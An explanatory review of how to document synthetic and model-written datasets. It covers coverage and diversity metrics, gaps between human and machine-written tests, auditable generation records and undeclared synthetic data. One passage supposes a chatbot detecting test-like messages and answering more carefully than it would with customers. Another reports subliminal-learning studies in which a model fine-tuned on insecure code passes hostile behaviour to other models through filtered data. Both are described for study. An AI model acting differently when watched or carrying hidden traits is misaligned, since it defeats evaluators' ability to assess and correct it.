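If 130 of the 200 messages have a generated item in their neighbourhood, coverage is 65%. Naeem and colleagues draw the neighbourhoods around the real items because generated sets tend to contain more outliers. An outlier has no close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is large and can include items it hardly resembles.

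A perfect generator does not always score 100% on coverage. If the generated items follow exactly the same distribution as the real messages and there are equally many of each, each successive neighbour of a real message is equally likely to be real or generated. The message goes uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of about $1/2^k$. A perfect generator would therefore score about 50% with $k=1$ and about 99.9% with $k=10$. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives the 99.9% figure as the expected value for its own test, which compared 4,096 real signals with 4,096 generated ones. A score of 65% would be poor with $k=10$ but surprisingly good with $k=1$. Generating more items also raises the expected score. With 1,000 generated items and 200 real messages, a perfect generator would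 score about 83% with $k=1$, up from 50%.

The measure is least strict for rare cases. If only three of the 200 messages concern medicines and $k=5$, the neighbourhood of each must extend to messages about other subjects to include five neighbours. A cookery item about vitamins might then count as covering a question about a dose. The user at the pharmacy chain would do better to collect a few dozen medical messages and compute coverage on those alone.

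### Diversity as an effective number

Neither kind of coverage measures whether the 25 items in a cell contain 25 different mistakes or one mistake worded 25 ways. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) addresses this with a method from ecology, where researchers convert the mix of species in a place into an effective number of species. A forest with ten species where nearly all the trees are oaks has an effective number not far above one.

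For text, the creators first choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. They enter the similarity of every pair into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. The eigenvalues are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like the shares of species in a forest. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

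$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

Take four items, of which two are the same message about the Great Wall and two are the same message about the memory of goldfish. If the two messages have nothing in common,

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is $\log 2$, so the score is 2, which matches the number of different messages. Four entirely different items would score 4. Three copies of one message and one copy of the other give eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼ and a score of about 1.75, which is below 2 because the two messages are not equally common.

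Real items are rarely identical or unrelated. Two items with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4, and two with a similarity of 0.3 score about 1.9. The same two items could get either score, depending on the embedding model. A model trained to capture meaning would put two messages about the Great Wall close together, while a model trained to capture style might separate them because one is curt and the other rambles.

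Friedman and Dieng point out a weakness in a more common measure, the average dissimilarity between pairs of items. Suppose a set consists of $m$ equally large groups of identical items, with no similarity between groups. The average dissimilarity is $1 - 1/m$, counting each item's comparison with itself. When the number of groups goes from 10 to 20, this average rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles.

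A high Vendi score doesn't mean that the items are good, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it beside a measure of quality. Random text, for example, is maximally diverse but useless, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and counted only programs that ran without error and behaved differently from the others. Models tuned to human preferences scored lower on a standard embedding-based measure of diversity than the untuned models they came from, but produced more distinct working programs. For the generator of mistaken opinions, the equivalent would be to count the different mistakes among items in which the user really is mistaken.

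Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 diversity measures that rely on embeddings and found that papers sometimes use the same name for different calculations. "Remote-Clique" is a sum of distances in one paper and an average in another. They tested whether each measure moved in the right direction on sets of 10,000 points when they changed one thing at a time: the number of groups, how evenly the points fell into the groups, or how far apart the groups were. The average distance between pairs, though the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three tests. Graph entropy did best overall. Their tests on real text used Wikipedia topics, so the ranking might not hold for diversity of style.

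If a card reports only "diversity: 0.71", a reader can't tell which formula and embedding model produced the figure, or which of three properties it mostly reflects.

### Telling generated items from human ones

To compare style, creators can train a classifier to tell their generated items from human-written ones, then test it on items of both kinds held back from training. On 100 held-back items, half of them generated, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. An accuracy of 86% is more than seven standard deviations above that, so the two kinds of item differ.

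A classifier may tell human messages from generated ones by something other than style. If the human messages are more often about football, it may have learned to look for football, so the creators should match the topics first. Its accuracy also doesn't show how the messages differ, whereas simpler figures do, such as the typical length of a message and the share that open with the same few words. Accuracy near 50% is only weak evidence that the messages are alike, because a better classifier might still tell them apart.

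A chatbot under test might detect the same regularities, treat the message as a test and respond more carefully than it would to a customer. The classifier's 86% accuracy shows that the regularities can be detected, but not that chatbots behave this way. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both kinds, whereas the chatbot gets one message and no labels.

### What to publish beside each figure

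These figures mean little without the choices behind them, so a measured entry for the generator has to be longer than four percentages. It might read:

> All figures are for the 1,000 released items. Two people read the items and sorted them into 40 cells (ten topics by four kinds of pressure, listed below), of which 31 hold at least 10 items. Our reference set is 200 English messages that adults sent to a general-purpose chatbot; three concern medicines. We found a generated neighbour for 65% of these messages, using embedding model E (version 2) and k = 5. The Vendi score, computed with the same embedding model and cosine similarity, is 61 for 200 items drawn at random and 94 for the 200 messages. A classifier distinguished items from messages on the same topics with 86% accuracy on 100 held-back examples, 50 of each.

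The two Vendi scores are for sets of the same size because the score cannot exceed the number of items, which gives a set of 1,000 an advantage over a set of 200. A score of 61 is hard to interpret on its own, but the people's messages scored about 50% higher.

The user at the pharmacy chain learns most from the description of the reference set. The set contains three messages about medicines, so the 65% figure has almost nothing to do with her customers. If the creators had used 200 messages from a homework site instead, the figure might have been much higher or lower for the same items. For similar reasons, Zamzmi and colleagues' card has a section on the patient data used for comparison, covering its origin, population, recording devices and known limitations.

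### Machine-written tests and human-written ones

Creators have little reason to document coverage, diversity and style unless these affect results. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic had language models write 154 datasets of test questions, the earliest large set of machine-written tests. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* reports that crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

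In 2024 other researchers re-examined one part of this work, 24,500 multiple-choice questions about 16 traits, such as a desire for power. People wrote about a third of the questions and models wrote the rest, covering the same traits. If both sets measured the same traits, a model should score about the same on each. GPT-3.5's scores on the two sets differed by 14 percentage points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones.

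That extreme case may be partly due to a labelling error. The researchers also reported that the power-seeking and wealth-seeking sets had inverted answer keys, and an inverted key turns a score of 12% into 88%. But they found significant differences for most of the other traits.

The human-written questions also had a fixed layout and always ended with "Answer:", while the machine-written ones never ended that way and had varied headings. Some machine-written questions appeared more than ten times, and a few included a note in the answer options marking the correct one. A simple classifier using a two-dimensional map of the embeddings separated the two sets with 99% accuracy, although the researchers struggled to tell them apart by eye.

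They then generated new questions with a newer model, better prompts and topics taken from the human-written questions. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, and the gap in scores shrank to 2 or 3 points. Coverage, style and the writing model all changed together, so it's unclear which of them narrowed the gap. The 70% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions were machine-written. On the original collection, always answering "machine" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

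The gap shows only that the human-written and machine-written questions were not interchangeable, even though they came under the same heading and had passed the same kind of human check. It does not show that the machine-written questions were the faulty ones. A language model acting as judge gave them an average of 8.1 out of 10, against 7.2 for the human-written questions.

### Valid but easier

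Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared generated questions with those in two reading comprehension tests carefully written by people. CondaQA tests what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the original datasets and refined their prompts until most of its questions met the original guidelines. One of the three judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers compared pairs of generated and original material without knowing which was which, and they tended to rate the generated material as good as the original or better.

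They then discarded questions on which human answerers disagreed and gave both versions to five models. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers. The DROP figures measure word overlap between the reply and the right answer, out of 100.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
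| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated versions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Their DROP results are more favorable to generated tests, because the five models rank in the same order on both versions. The samples were small, so the CondaQA result shows that the order can change but not how often it will.

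A card that reported only validity would have left all this out. Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated questions follow regular patterns or are less inventive than the human ones, and they found that the human CondaQA questions were significantly longer. They also wonder whether their structured prompts and filters, which raised validity, made the questions easier. Simula's filter threw out a disproportionate share of the harder mathematics problems, which suggests that filtering can have this effect.

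Generated tests can be harder than the tests they imitate. *YourBench* (2025) introduces a program that writes questions from any collection of documents, and uses it to imitate seven subjects of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for language models. The new questions were harder than the originals. The paper reports that they preserved the ranking of the models perfectly, but that result rests on seven averages. Since the paper tested eight models on seven subjects, it isn't clear what was averaged. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, the correlation with the original scores was only 0.38. The imitation may be good enough for an overall ranking, but it is a poor guide to how a model will do in a single subject such as anatomy.

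The same team also found a trade-off between validity and diversity. They had 26 models write questions, and 20 trained annotators checked a sample of 2,000 for clarity and for whether the source document answered them. About 85% passed. OpenAI's o3 mini had one of the highest validity scores, 0.96, but its questions were among the more repetitive. Qwen2.5 32B had a diversity score of 0.93 but somewhat lower validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, so the trade-off doesn't hold for every model. The diversity scores are relative to the other models in the trial, so readers can't compare the 0.93 with a figure from another card.

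Zheng and colleagues compared the share of broken items with how well the remaining items separate strong models from weak ones. Across six models that wrote tests, those that produced more broken items tended to produce tests with weaker separation (correlation −0.62). The researchers infer that many apparently hard suites are hard because the questions are ambiguous or wrong. The evidence is thin, since there are only six models and the correlation weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

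### The same questions in other people's words

In all these comparisons, the questions differed in content as well as wording. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) kept the content fixed and had a language model rewrite the questions of three benchmarks in the voices of invented people. They combined 100 short character sketches with twelve details of age, education, native language, or gender and sexual identity, which gave up to 1,200 versions of each question. A model also checked the versions and removed those that had lost information needed for the answer. Ten models then answered the rewritten questions, which tested conversation-based question answering, common sense and programming.

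Wording alone clearly affected scores. Truong and colleagues report average gaps between the best and worst groups of personas of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on the three benchmarks. These appear to be relative changes, because in their example Qwen-3-32b went from 0.18 to 0.12 on the programming benchmark, which is only six points but a third of its score. The personas with the worst results tended to write simpler sentences and to hedge more. Nine of the 14 personas that most consistently did badly had the detail "less than high school-educated".

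The order of the ten models hardly changed, probably because they differed widely in ability. The effect could be larger on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. In a simulation with the public rankings for the programming benchmark, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, depending on the mix of personas.

The personas are a language model's imitation of how such people write, and Truong and colleagues warn against reading the results as facts about real groups. If the 1,000 items from the generator of mistaken opinions are all in the fluent, tidy prose that language models tend to produce, the failure rate may not hold for customers who write differently, and a user would want to know that from the card.

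### Gaming and false confidence

Critics of measurement can point out that creators will work towards whatever figure a card requires. The generator's creators could easily raise their figures without improving any items. They could raise coverage from 77.5% to 90% by lowering the minimum per cell, or to 100% by merging the kinds of pressure and counting only topics. They could also try several embedding models and publish the highest Vendi score.

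Zamzmi and colleagues begin their criteria with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They recommend reporting many measures together, because creators who tune their data only to resemble patient data would do worse on other measures, such as coverage or violations of anatomy. They also want results from a real task and from expert inspection on the same card, and say that the aim is not to name a best dataset. Zheng and colleagues likewise advise treating a test's difficulty as a merit only where few items are broken and the rest separate strong models from weak ones.

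This reply is convincing when improving one measure worsens another. Dropping every awkward item would raise the validity of the generator's output but empty some of the 40 cells. The reply is less convincing when the measures share a component. Nearest-neighbour coverage and the Vendi score can both depend on one embedding model, so choosing a favourable model improves both scores. If the creators name the model and release the reference set, another researcher can repeat the calculation with a different model, but creators often can't release patients' records or customers' conversations.

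Grades can hide how a measure was defined. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest combining the measures under each criterion into one score and labelling it with thresholds, such as "good" for 80 and above and "moderate" for 70 to 80. On that scale, the generator's coverage would be moderate if a cell needs at least ten items to count as covered, and good if it needs at least five. Zamzmi and colleagues also recommend publishing the individual figures, which are more useful than the grade when their definitions are included.

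False confidence is harder to guard against, because accurate figures can produce it too. The validity rates that Gill and colleagues measured were correct, but a reader could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about difficulty. A reader also can't tell from "31 of 40" why the other nine cells are short, so the creators still have to explain that in words. Winata and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they say that their rubric should guide expert reviewers, not replace them. A figure that creators computed wrongly, or on a different run from the one they released, also looks the same on the card as a correct one.

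## Generation records that outsiders can check

A third group of researchers thinks documentation is worth little unless outsiders can test its claims. They want creators to publish enough about how they made the data for others to repeat a step or catch a false statement. Synthetic data suits this approach because, unlike a survey from 2011, a generator can be run again by anyone who has the program.

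### A card with a claim that can be false

*A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) works this out in detail for tables of records. Most of the team were at the Alan Turing Institute or the UK's Office for National Statistics, which holds confidential data that researchers want to study. In the paper's scenario, an analyst isn't allowed to see the real records, but the office offers to run her code on them once. She needs realistic practice data to write the code, and the office wants that data to reveal only what it is willing to publish.

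Before anyone looks at the data, the analyst and the office agree on a set of statistics that are sufficient for her task and safe to release. Someone then builds a generator to use only those statistics, and the office audits it to see whether it uses anything else.

The generator card declares which statistics count as safe, what values they take in the real data, and which generator produced the output. Let $\mathcal{G}(d)$ be the distribution of synthetic datasets that the generator produces from an input dataset $d$, let $\phi(d)$ be the safe statistics of $d$, and let $D$ be the real data. The card is true if

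$$\mathcal{G}(d) = \mathcal{G}(D) \quad \text{for every } d \text{ with } \phi(d) = \phi(D).$$

In other words, two inputs with the same safe statistics must lead to the same output, however much they differ otherwise.

### How the audit finds a leak

Suppose the office has records on 1,000 people, of whom half have a job and half have a long-term illness. It will publish those two shares, but not how many ill people work. The auditor makes up one dataset in which the same 500 people have both the job and the illness, and another in which nobody has both. Both shares are 50% in each dataset, so a generator that uses only the shares treats the datasets alike. About a quarter of its synthetic people might be both ill and working, whichever dataset it is given. If that fraction is near a half for one dataset and near zero for the other, the generator is using the overlap between illness and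 work, which the card rules out.

A real dataset has many private statistics, and the auditor doesn't know which of them might leak. She therefore starts with a random mixture of them and builds two datasets that differ as much as possible in that mixture while sharing all the safe statistics. She runs the generator several times on each and measures how far each private statistic moved in the output. She then combines the statistics into a single score $g$, which gives the most weight to those that moved most. Next she builds a new pair of datasets, as far apart as possible on this score, and runs the generator $K$ times on each. If $D^+_k$ and $D^-_k$ are the outputs from the new pair, she reports a leak when

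$$\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(D^+_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(D^-_k)\right| > \tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ taken from a t-test. She needs the new pair because some statistics will have moved by chance in the first outputs, and she chose the score to fit those outputs.

Houssiau and colleagues tried this on a public 1% sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales, with about 570,000 records. They set three tasks, such as measuring the gender gap within each occupation, and ran two generators, each in an honest version and a dishonest one that also used statistics missing from its card. With ten runs per dataset, the honest versions had p-values between 0.47 and 0.95, which gave no sign of a leak. For the dishonest versions, every p-value was below $10^{-32}$. SynthPop, a general-purpose generator that isn't limited to agreed statistics, failed just as clearly. It also reproduced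 the real gender gap about ten times more closely than the honest generators did, so limiting a generator to the agreed statistics so that it can pass an audit may make its data less accurate.

The dishonest versions could draw on a whole extra table, so these results don't show how small a leak the audit would catch. In the largest task, the private statistics had about 1.6 million dimensions and the audit searched a random selection based on 1,000 statistics, so it could have missed a leak elsewhere.

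The audit also requires that the safe statistics form a linear space, as counts and tables do, and that the generator draw each record independently from one distribution. Houssiau and colleagues assume that this distribution depends only on the input, though repeated runs make up for some randomness in training. They also assume that private statistics carry over to the output roughly in proportion. If they carry over in a more complicated way, the audit may miss a leak. A clear difference between the outputs is still evidence of a leak, but passing the audit does not prove that there is none.

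An auditor can't swap the text a language model learned from, as she could the census records, but she can swap the input the creators gave it. If the pharmacy chain generated messages from its own transcripts and said it had used only the number of questions per subject, she could feed in transcripts from different patients with the same counts and compare the results.

### What to record about a language-model generator

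Most dataset creators who generate data with language models publish far less than an auditor would need. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of synthetic medical text, concludes that results depend on the exact generator, prompt, temperature and filters, and that few of these are reported in enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the data.

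The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024) is a useful starting point. It has five sections: an introduction with the date of generation and a contact, the sources, the purpose and known limitations, the methods, and the structure of the data. Under methods, creators give the name and version of any software, the random seeds, any checks for matches with real records, how they judged quality, and the steps to reproduce the data. If they cannot share the code, they have to explain why. They also put "synthetic" in the title and start every variable name with "synth_", so the warning remains when someone copies a column into another file.

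The standard suits artificial versions of restricted datasets, which are the main subject of the Service's guidance page, *Synthetic data collections*. For data generated by language models, it doesn't cover prompts, rejected items or changes made by hand.

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, kept a much fuller record. They built a set of 534,000 medical questions and answers for training models, most of it synthetic, and released the code and outputs of every step. They named the generating model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. A creator who uses a commercial model should give the dated release as well as the product name, since a provider can update a model without renaming it. The record should also state whether anyone fine-tuned the model and include its standing instructions (the system prompt).

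The team also printed its prompts in full. An early prompt told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". Four clinicians reviewed it and warned that "outdated" might backfire in places with few medical resources, so the team narrowed the instruction. If the team had published only a summary, such as "we asked for sound medical practice", later reviewers could not have seen this problem.

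The record should list the seed data, which are the examples or documents that creators put into prompts for the model to work from, and explain why people first collected them. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) found that 47 of 52 papers on synthetic text reused existing datasets. One of these papers defined its self-harm category as content that encourages self-harm, but drew on a dataset built to separate depression from suicidal tendencies. A user who relied on the category's name would misunderstand what went into it.

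The sampling settings include the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each question that had a known answer up to eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They dropped the questions it never got right, about 8% of the multiple-choice ones. This probably removed some hard questions along with the faulty ones, which readers can suspect only because the team published the rule and the rate.

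The record should also include rejected items, because synthetic data is "selected, not merely generated" (*NeMo Data Designer*, 2026). *NeMo Data Designer*, which describes a toolkit for making such data, recommends keeping the seed identifiers, prompts, model names, scores and dropped examples during development. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does much of this automatically. The software keeps a history for each item that users can add to but not rewrite, and stores a reason with every rejection.

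A record should also cover manual work and known errors. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician checked 60 items from an earlier version and rejected ten. The team then changed the process to prevent the errors the clinician had found, so the rejection rate does not describe the released data. Two language models also checked samples of the data but caught only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. A record that gave only the models' verdicts would have overstated the data's quality.

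Creators should give the generating model's date and terms of use. Some providers forbid customers to build competing products from a model's output, so a downstream user who trains on the generated items may unknowingly break the terms. The seed data can also be restricted, if the creators used texts they had no right to redistribute.

### A record for the generator of mistaken opinions

Here is a short record for the running example, with a column on how an outsider could check each entry.

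| Field | The creators' entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing model | Model W, release of 3 March 2026, through the provider's API; not fine-tuned; no system prompt | Rerun the prompts while the release is still available and compare the results |
| Filtering model | Model F, version 1.2, open weights | Download it and repeat the filtering |
| Prompts | Full text of both prompts, attached | Read them |
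| Seed data | Ten topics and four kinds of pressure that we wrote ourselves; no real messages | Look for them in the prompts and code |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; topic and pressure drawn at random with equal chances, seed 17; the provider offers no seed for the text itself | Rerun the draw and compare it with the labels on the items |
| Rejections | 1,640 written; 590 rejected by the filter, 50 as duplicates. Highest filter rejection rates: medieval kings 82%, football 80% | Read the 640 rejected items, attached |
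| Human edits | We reworded 14 items, marked in the file | Compare them with the original wording, attached |
| Known failures | The user's opinion was defensible in 4 of 100 items that a colleague checked | Check another 100 |
| Date | 9 March 2026 | Compare with the provider's list of releases |
| Terms | The provider forbids using output to build competing models | Read the provider's terms for that date |

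The rejection rates explain why some cells had so few items, which the creators' coverage figure left open. Nine of the 40 cells had fewer than ten items, and eight of those nine were on medieval kings or football. The creators requested as many items on those topics as on the others, but the filter rejected most of them. Outsiders can read the rejected football items to check whether the opinions really were debatable or whether Model F knows little about football.

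The filter entry is the easiest for outsiders to check, because Model F and its inputs are public. Only the provider could confirm that Model W wrote the items, and a rerun that gives similar text is weak evidence of this.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Users who want to train on generated data have another reason to ask which model wrote it. A model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases is one example.

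Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Copies trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction showed no comparable change.

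Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with a more worrying trait. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code also behaves badly in other ways. They had it write numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for models trained on numbers from well-behaved versions. In another test, the insecure-code model wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. After a filter removed wrong answers and anything suspicious, a model trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers about 8% of the time.

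Cloud and colleagues argue that the signal is not a hidden meaning in the numbers. The effect did not appear when they put the same data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, or between most pairs of different models. It did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. They also proved that if one network takes a small training step, and a second network with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating it on any data, the second cannot move away from the trait and almost always moves closer to it.

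*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found it uneven. After training on numbers from a copy told to admire Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him as its favourite politician in 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% in the control. Preference for some animals, such as elephants, fell. A third model family, Ministral, hardly changed.

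Earlier in 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that subliminal learning disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a model named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when the conversation opened with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

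Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when training all the weights, so it is not caused only by LoRA. They also found that it could pass between models with different starting weights, though much more weakly. A run succeeded if the trained model showed the preference more strongly than every control. When the two models were identical, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. These were small models, mostly with 160 million weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between the larger OLMo and Qwen models. Both results could hold if the effect between different models is usually too small to notice.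 Ordinary text may be riskier than numbers, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which it carried preferences between model families.

Inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas apart from ordinary numbers, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Cloud and colleagues therefore think safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from as well as how models behave.

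The creators therefore have to report any fine-tuning and system prompts for the writing model, as well as its name. The name lets a user pick a model from a different family to train, which should reduce the risk. But "GPT-4.1" would also have been a true answer for the version trained on insecure code. This doesn't affect the user at the pharmacy chain if she only tests her chatbot on the items, but it would matter if she trained the chatbot on them, especially if she started from Model W.

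### Detecting synthetic data that nobody declared

A generation record doesn't help if a product's creators never disclose that they used synthetic data. Some laws now require this disclosure. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tried to determine from the product alone whether its creators had used synthetic data.

The method is mainly meant for classifiers, such as spam filters, that an auditor can query but not inspect. The auditor knows the task, so she collects real examples and has a language model write synthetic ones. She trains ten classifiers on real data and ten on data that is partly or wholly synthetic, then tests all twenty on 200 synthetic texts. Those trained on synthetic data tend to be more confident about these texts because they have learned the patterns of machine writing. She finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups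 and uses it to judge whether the audited classifier was trained on synthetic data. The computing costs less than two dollars.

In the tests, half the targets had trained on synthetic data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method was right for 86.8% of classifiers on average. A similar method reached 88.0% for models that write summaries, and another reached 96.6% for statistical plots. An auditor who could look inside the classifier and train 100 of her own reached 94.4%. The choice of query texts also matters. When Wu and colleagues queried one type of classifier with real texts, accuracy was 93% if the synthetic group had trained only on synthetic data, but about 68% if it had trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data.

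These accuracies would mean less if few products used synthetic data. Suppose one product in ten did, and the method was wrong 13% of the time both for products that used it and for those that didn't. Out of 1,000 products, it would flag about 87 that had used synthetic data and 117 that hadn't. A flag would be a reason to ask the maker for records, but it wouldn't prove that the maker had used synthetic data. Wu and colleagues also audited only small models fine-tuned for one job, not chatbots. The method gives only a yes or no answer, so a user still wouldn't know about the prompts, the filters or any traits.

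### Withdrawn models, changing outputs and secrets

Even a perfect record is of limited use if the model is no longer available. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiments with GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offered fine-tuning for those models. They used open models instead, so they couldn't tell whether a difference from the original result came from the change of model or from the effect itself. Creators who choose a model with open weights avoid this problem, as long as someone keeps a copy. Creators who need a commercial model can at least release all of its output, including the rejected items.

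Outputs also change from run to run even when the model is still available. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025), a released generator of short test questions, accepts a random seed, but some providers ignore the seed. The program therefore also computes a hash of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A user can use the hashes to confirm that she has the original items, but not that the recorded prompt produced them.

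Two datasets made from the same record can have different effects on a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the random seed for generating the data affected the result much more than the seed for training on it. Creators can run the generator several times and publish the range of results. If one chatbot's failure rate varies between 31% and 38% over five runs, a user won't draw conclusions from a two-point difference between chatbots tested on different runs.

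Secrecy is harder to deal with because creators sometimes have good reasons for it. They may have seeded their prompts with patients' letters, or may want to stop developers from training on the test. The audit by Houssiau and colleagues shows that an auditor can sometimes test a claim without seeing inside the generator, provided she can run it on inputs of her choice. Creators could also publish a hash of the prompt file at release and show the file to an auditor in confidence. She could then confirm that the file hadn't changed, but she would have to rerun the prompts to see whether they produce items like the released ones.

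### Intended use of the generator

A generator needs its own statement of intended use, separate from the one for the released sample, because a user who changes the settings can no longer rely on the original record. The 1,000 items are suitable for comparing chatbots, and the generator is suitable for making more such items. How far users can change the original settings is a separate question.

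Houssiau and colleagues tested PATEGAN, a general-purpose generator, on a task it wasn't designed for. They trained a program on its output to predict people's health. The program was right 46% of the time on further synthetic records but 21% of the time on real ones. An analyst with only the synthetic data would have believed the 46%. The generators the researchers built for this task gave less misleading results, but covered only the seven attributes it needed. The researchers advise creators to make data for a specific task and to be clear about its limits for other tasks.

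For the generator of mistaken opinions, the creators could list the changes that users are likely to make:

| The user's change | What the record still covers | What the user has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it again with the same settings | Prompts, topics, filter | Number of items per cell, duplicates, share of sound items |
| Asks for 10,000 items | Prompts, topics, filter | Whether the same mistakes keep coming back |
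| Adds gardening as a topic | Prompts, kinds of pressure | Whether Model F can recognise a mistaken opinion about gardening |
| Adds medicines | Prompts, kinds of pressure | Every item, with an expert; we advise against it |
| Replaces Model W | Topics, filter | Style, difficulty and, if she trains on the items, the new model's traits |
| Translates the prompts into Spanish | Topics | Everything else |

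The user at the pharmacy chain needs the row on medicines. Before she generates anything, she could have her pharmacist write 50 statements about doses, half of them wrong, and test whether Model F can tell which are wrong. This would take an afternoon. If the model misjudges ten, she knows the filter isn't accurate enough for her purpose.

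## Required and standardised documentation

The record for the generator of mistaken opinions would help the user at the pharmacy chain far more than the people who had to write it, who already know why so few football items survived the filter. A fourth group of researchers and officials therefore doubts that creators will reliably document their data by choice. They think conferences, hosting platforms and legislators should require documentation in a common form, so that readers can compare datasets.

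### Why practitioners skip it

The most direct evidence comes from the people who would have to write the documentation. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people from four teams at one large technology company twice each in the summer of 2020. Between the interviews, they gave each person a 15-page form with all the datasheet questions to answer about a dataset the person had recently worked with.

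Before the exercise, most participants kept information about their data in wikis, slides, emails and code comments. Several thought the code that built a dataset was its best description. They agreed that documentation was useful, but writing it competed with work that their employer valued more. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one said. They wrote down what they needed themselves, mainly whether company policy allowed them to use the data, and paid much less attention to whether anyone should use it for a given purpose.

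Of the 11 completed forms that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered only the opening part of each question and ignored the request to explain. Five answered the question about unsuitable uses with some version of "no". When participants didn't know something, they usually left the answer blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague.

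The exercise was artificial, and Heger and colleagues warn against treating it as a test of datasheets. Nobody was going to use the forms, all the participants worked for the same company, and ten of the 14 chose datasets that keep growing, which the questions don't suit well. But the exceptions fit the explanation that people document when they expect to gain from it. One team had started keeping provenance files after building a model on data that turned out to be unusable because nobody had recorded its origin. Two researchers who planned to publish their dataset liked the questions about maintenance, which most of the others thought irrelevant. Participants also said they would be more willing to spend the time if a completed form sped up the company's approval process.

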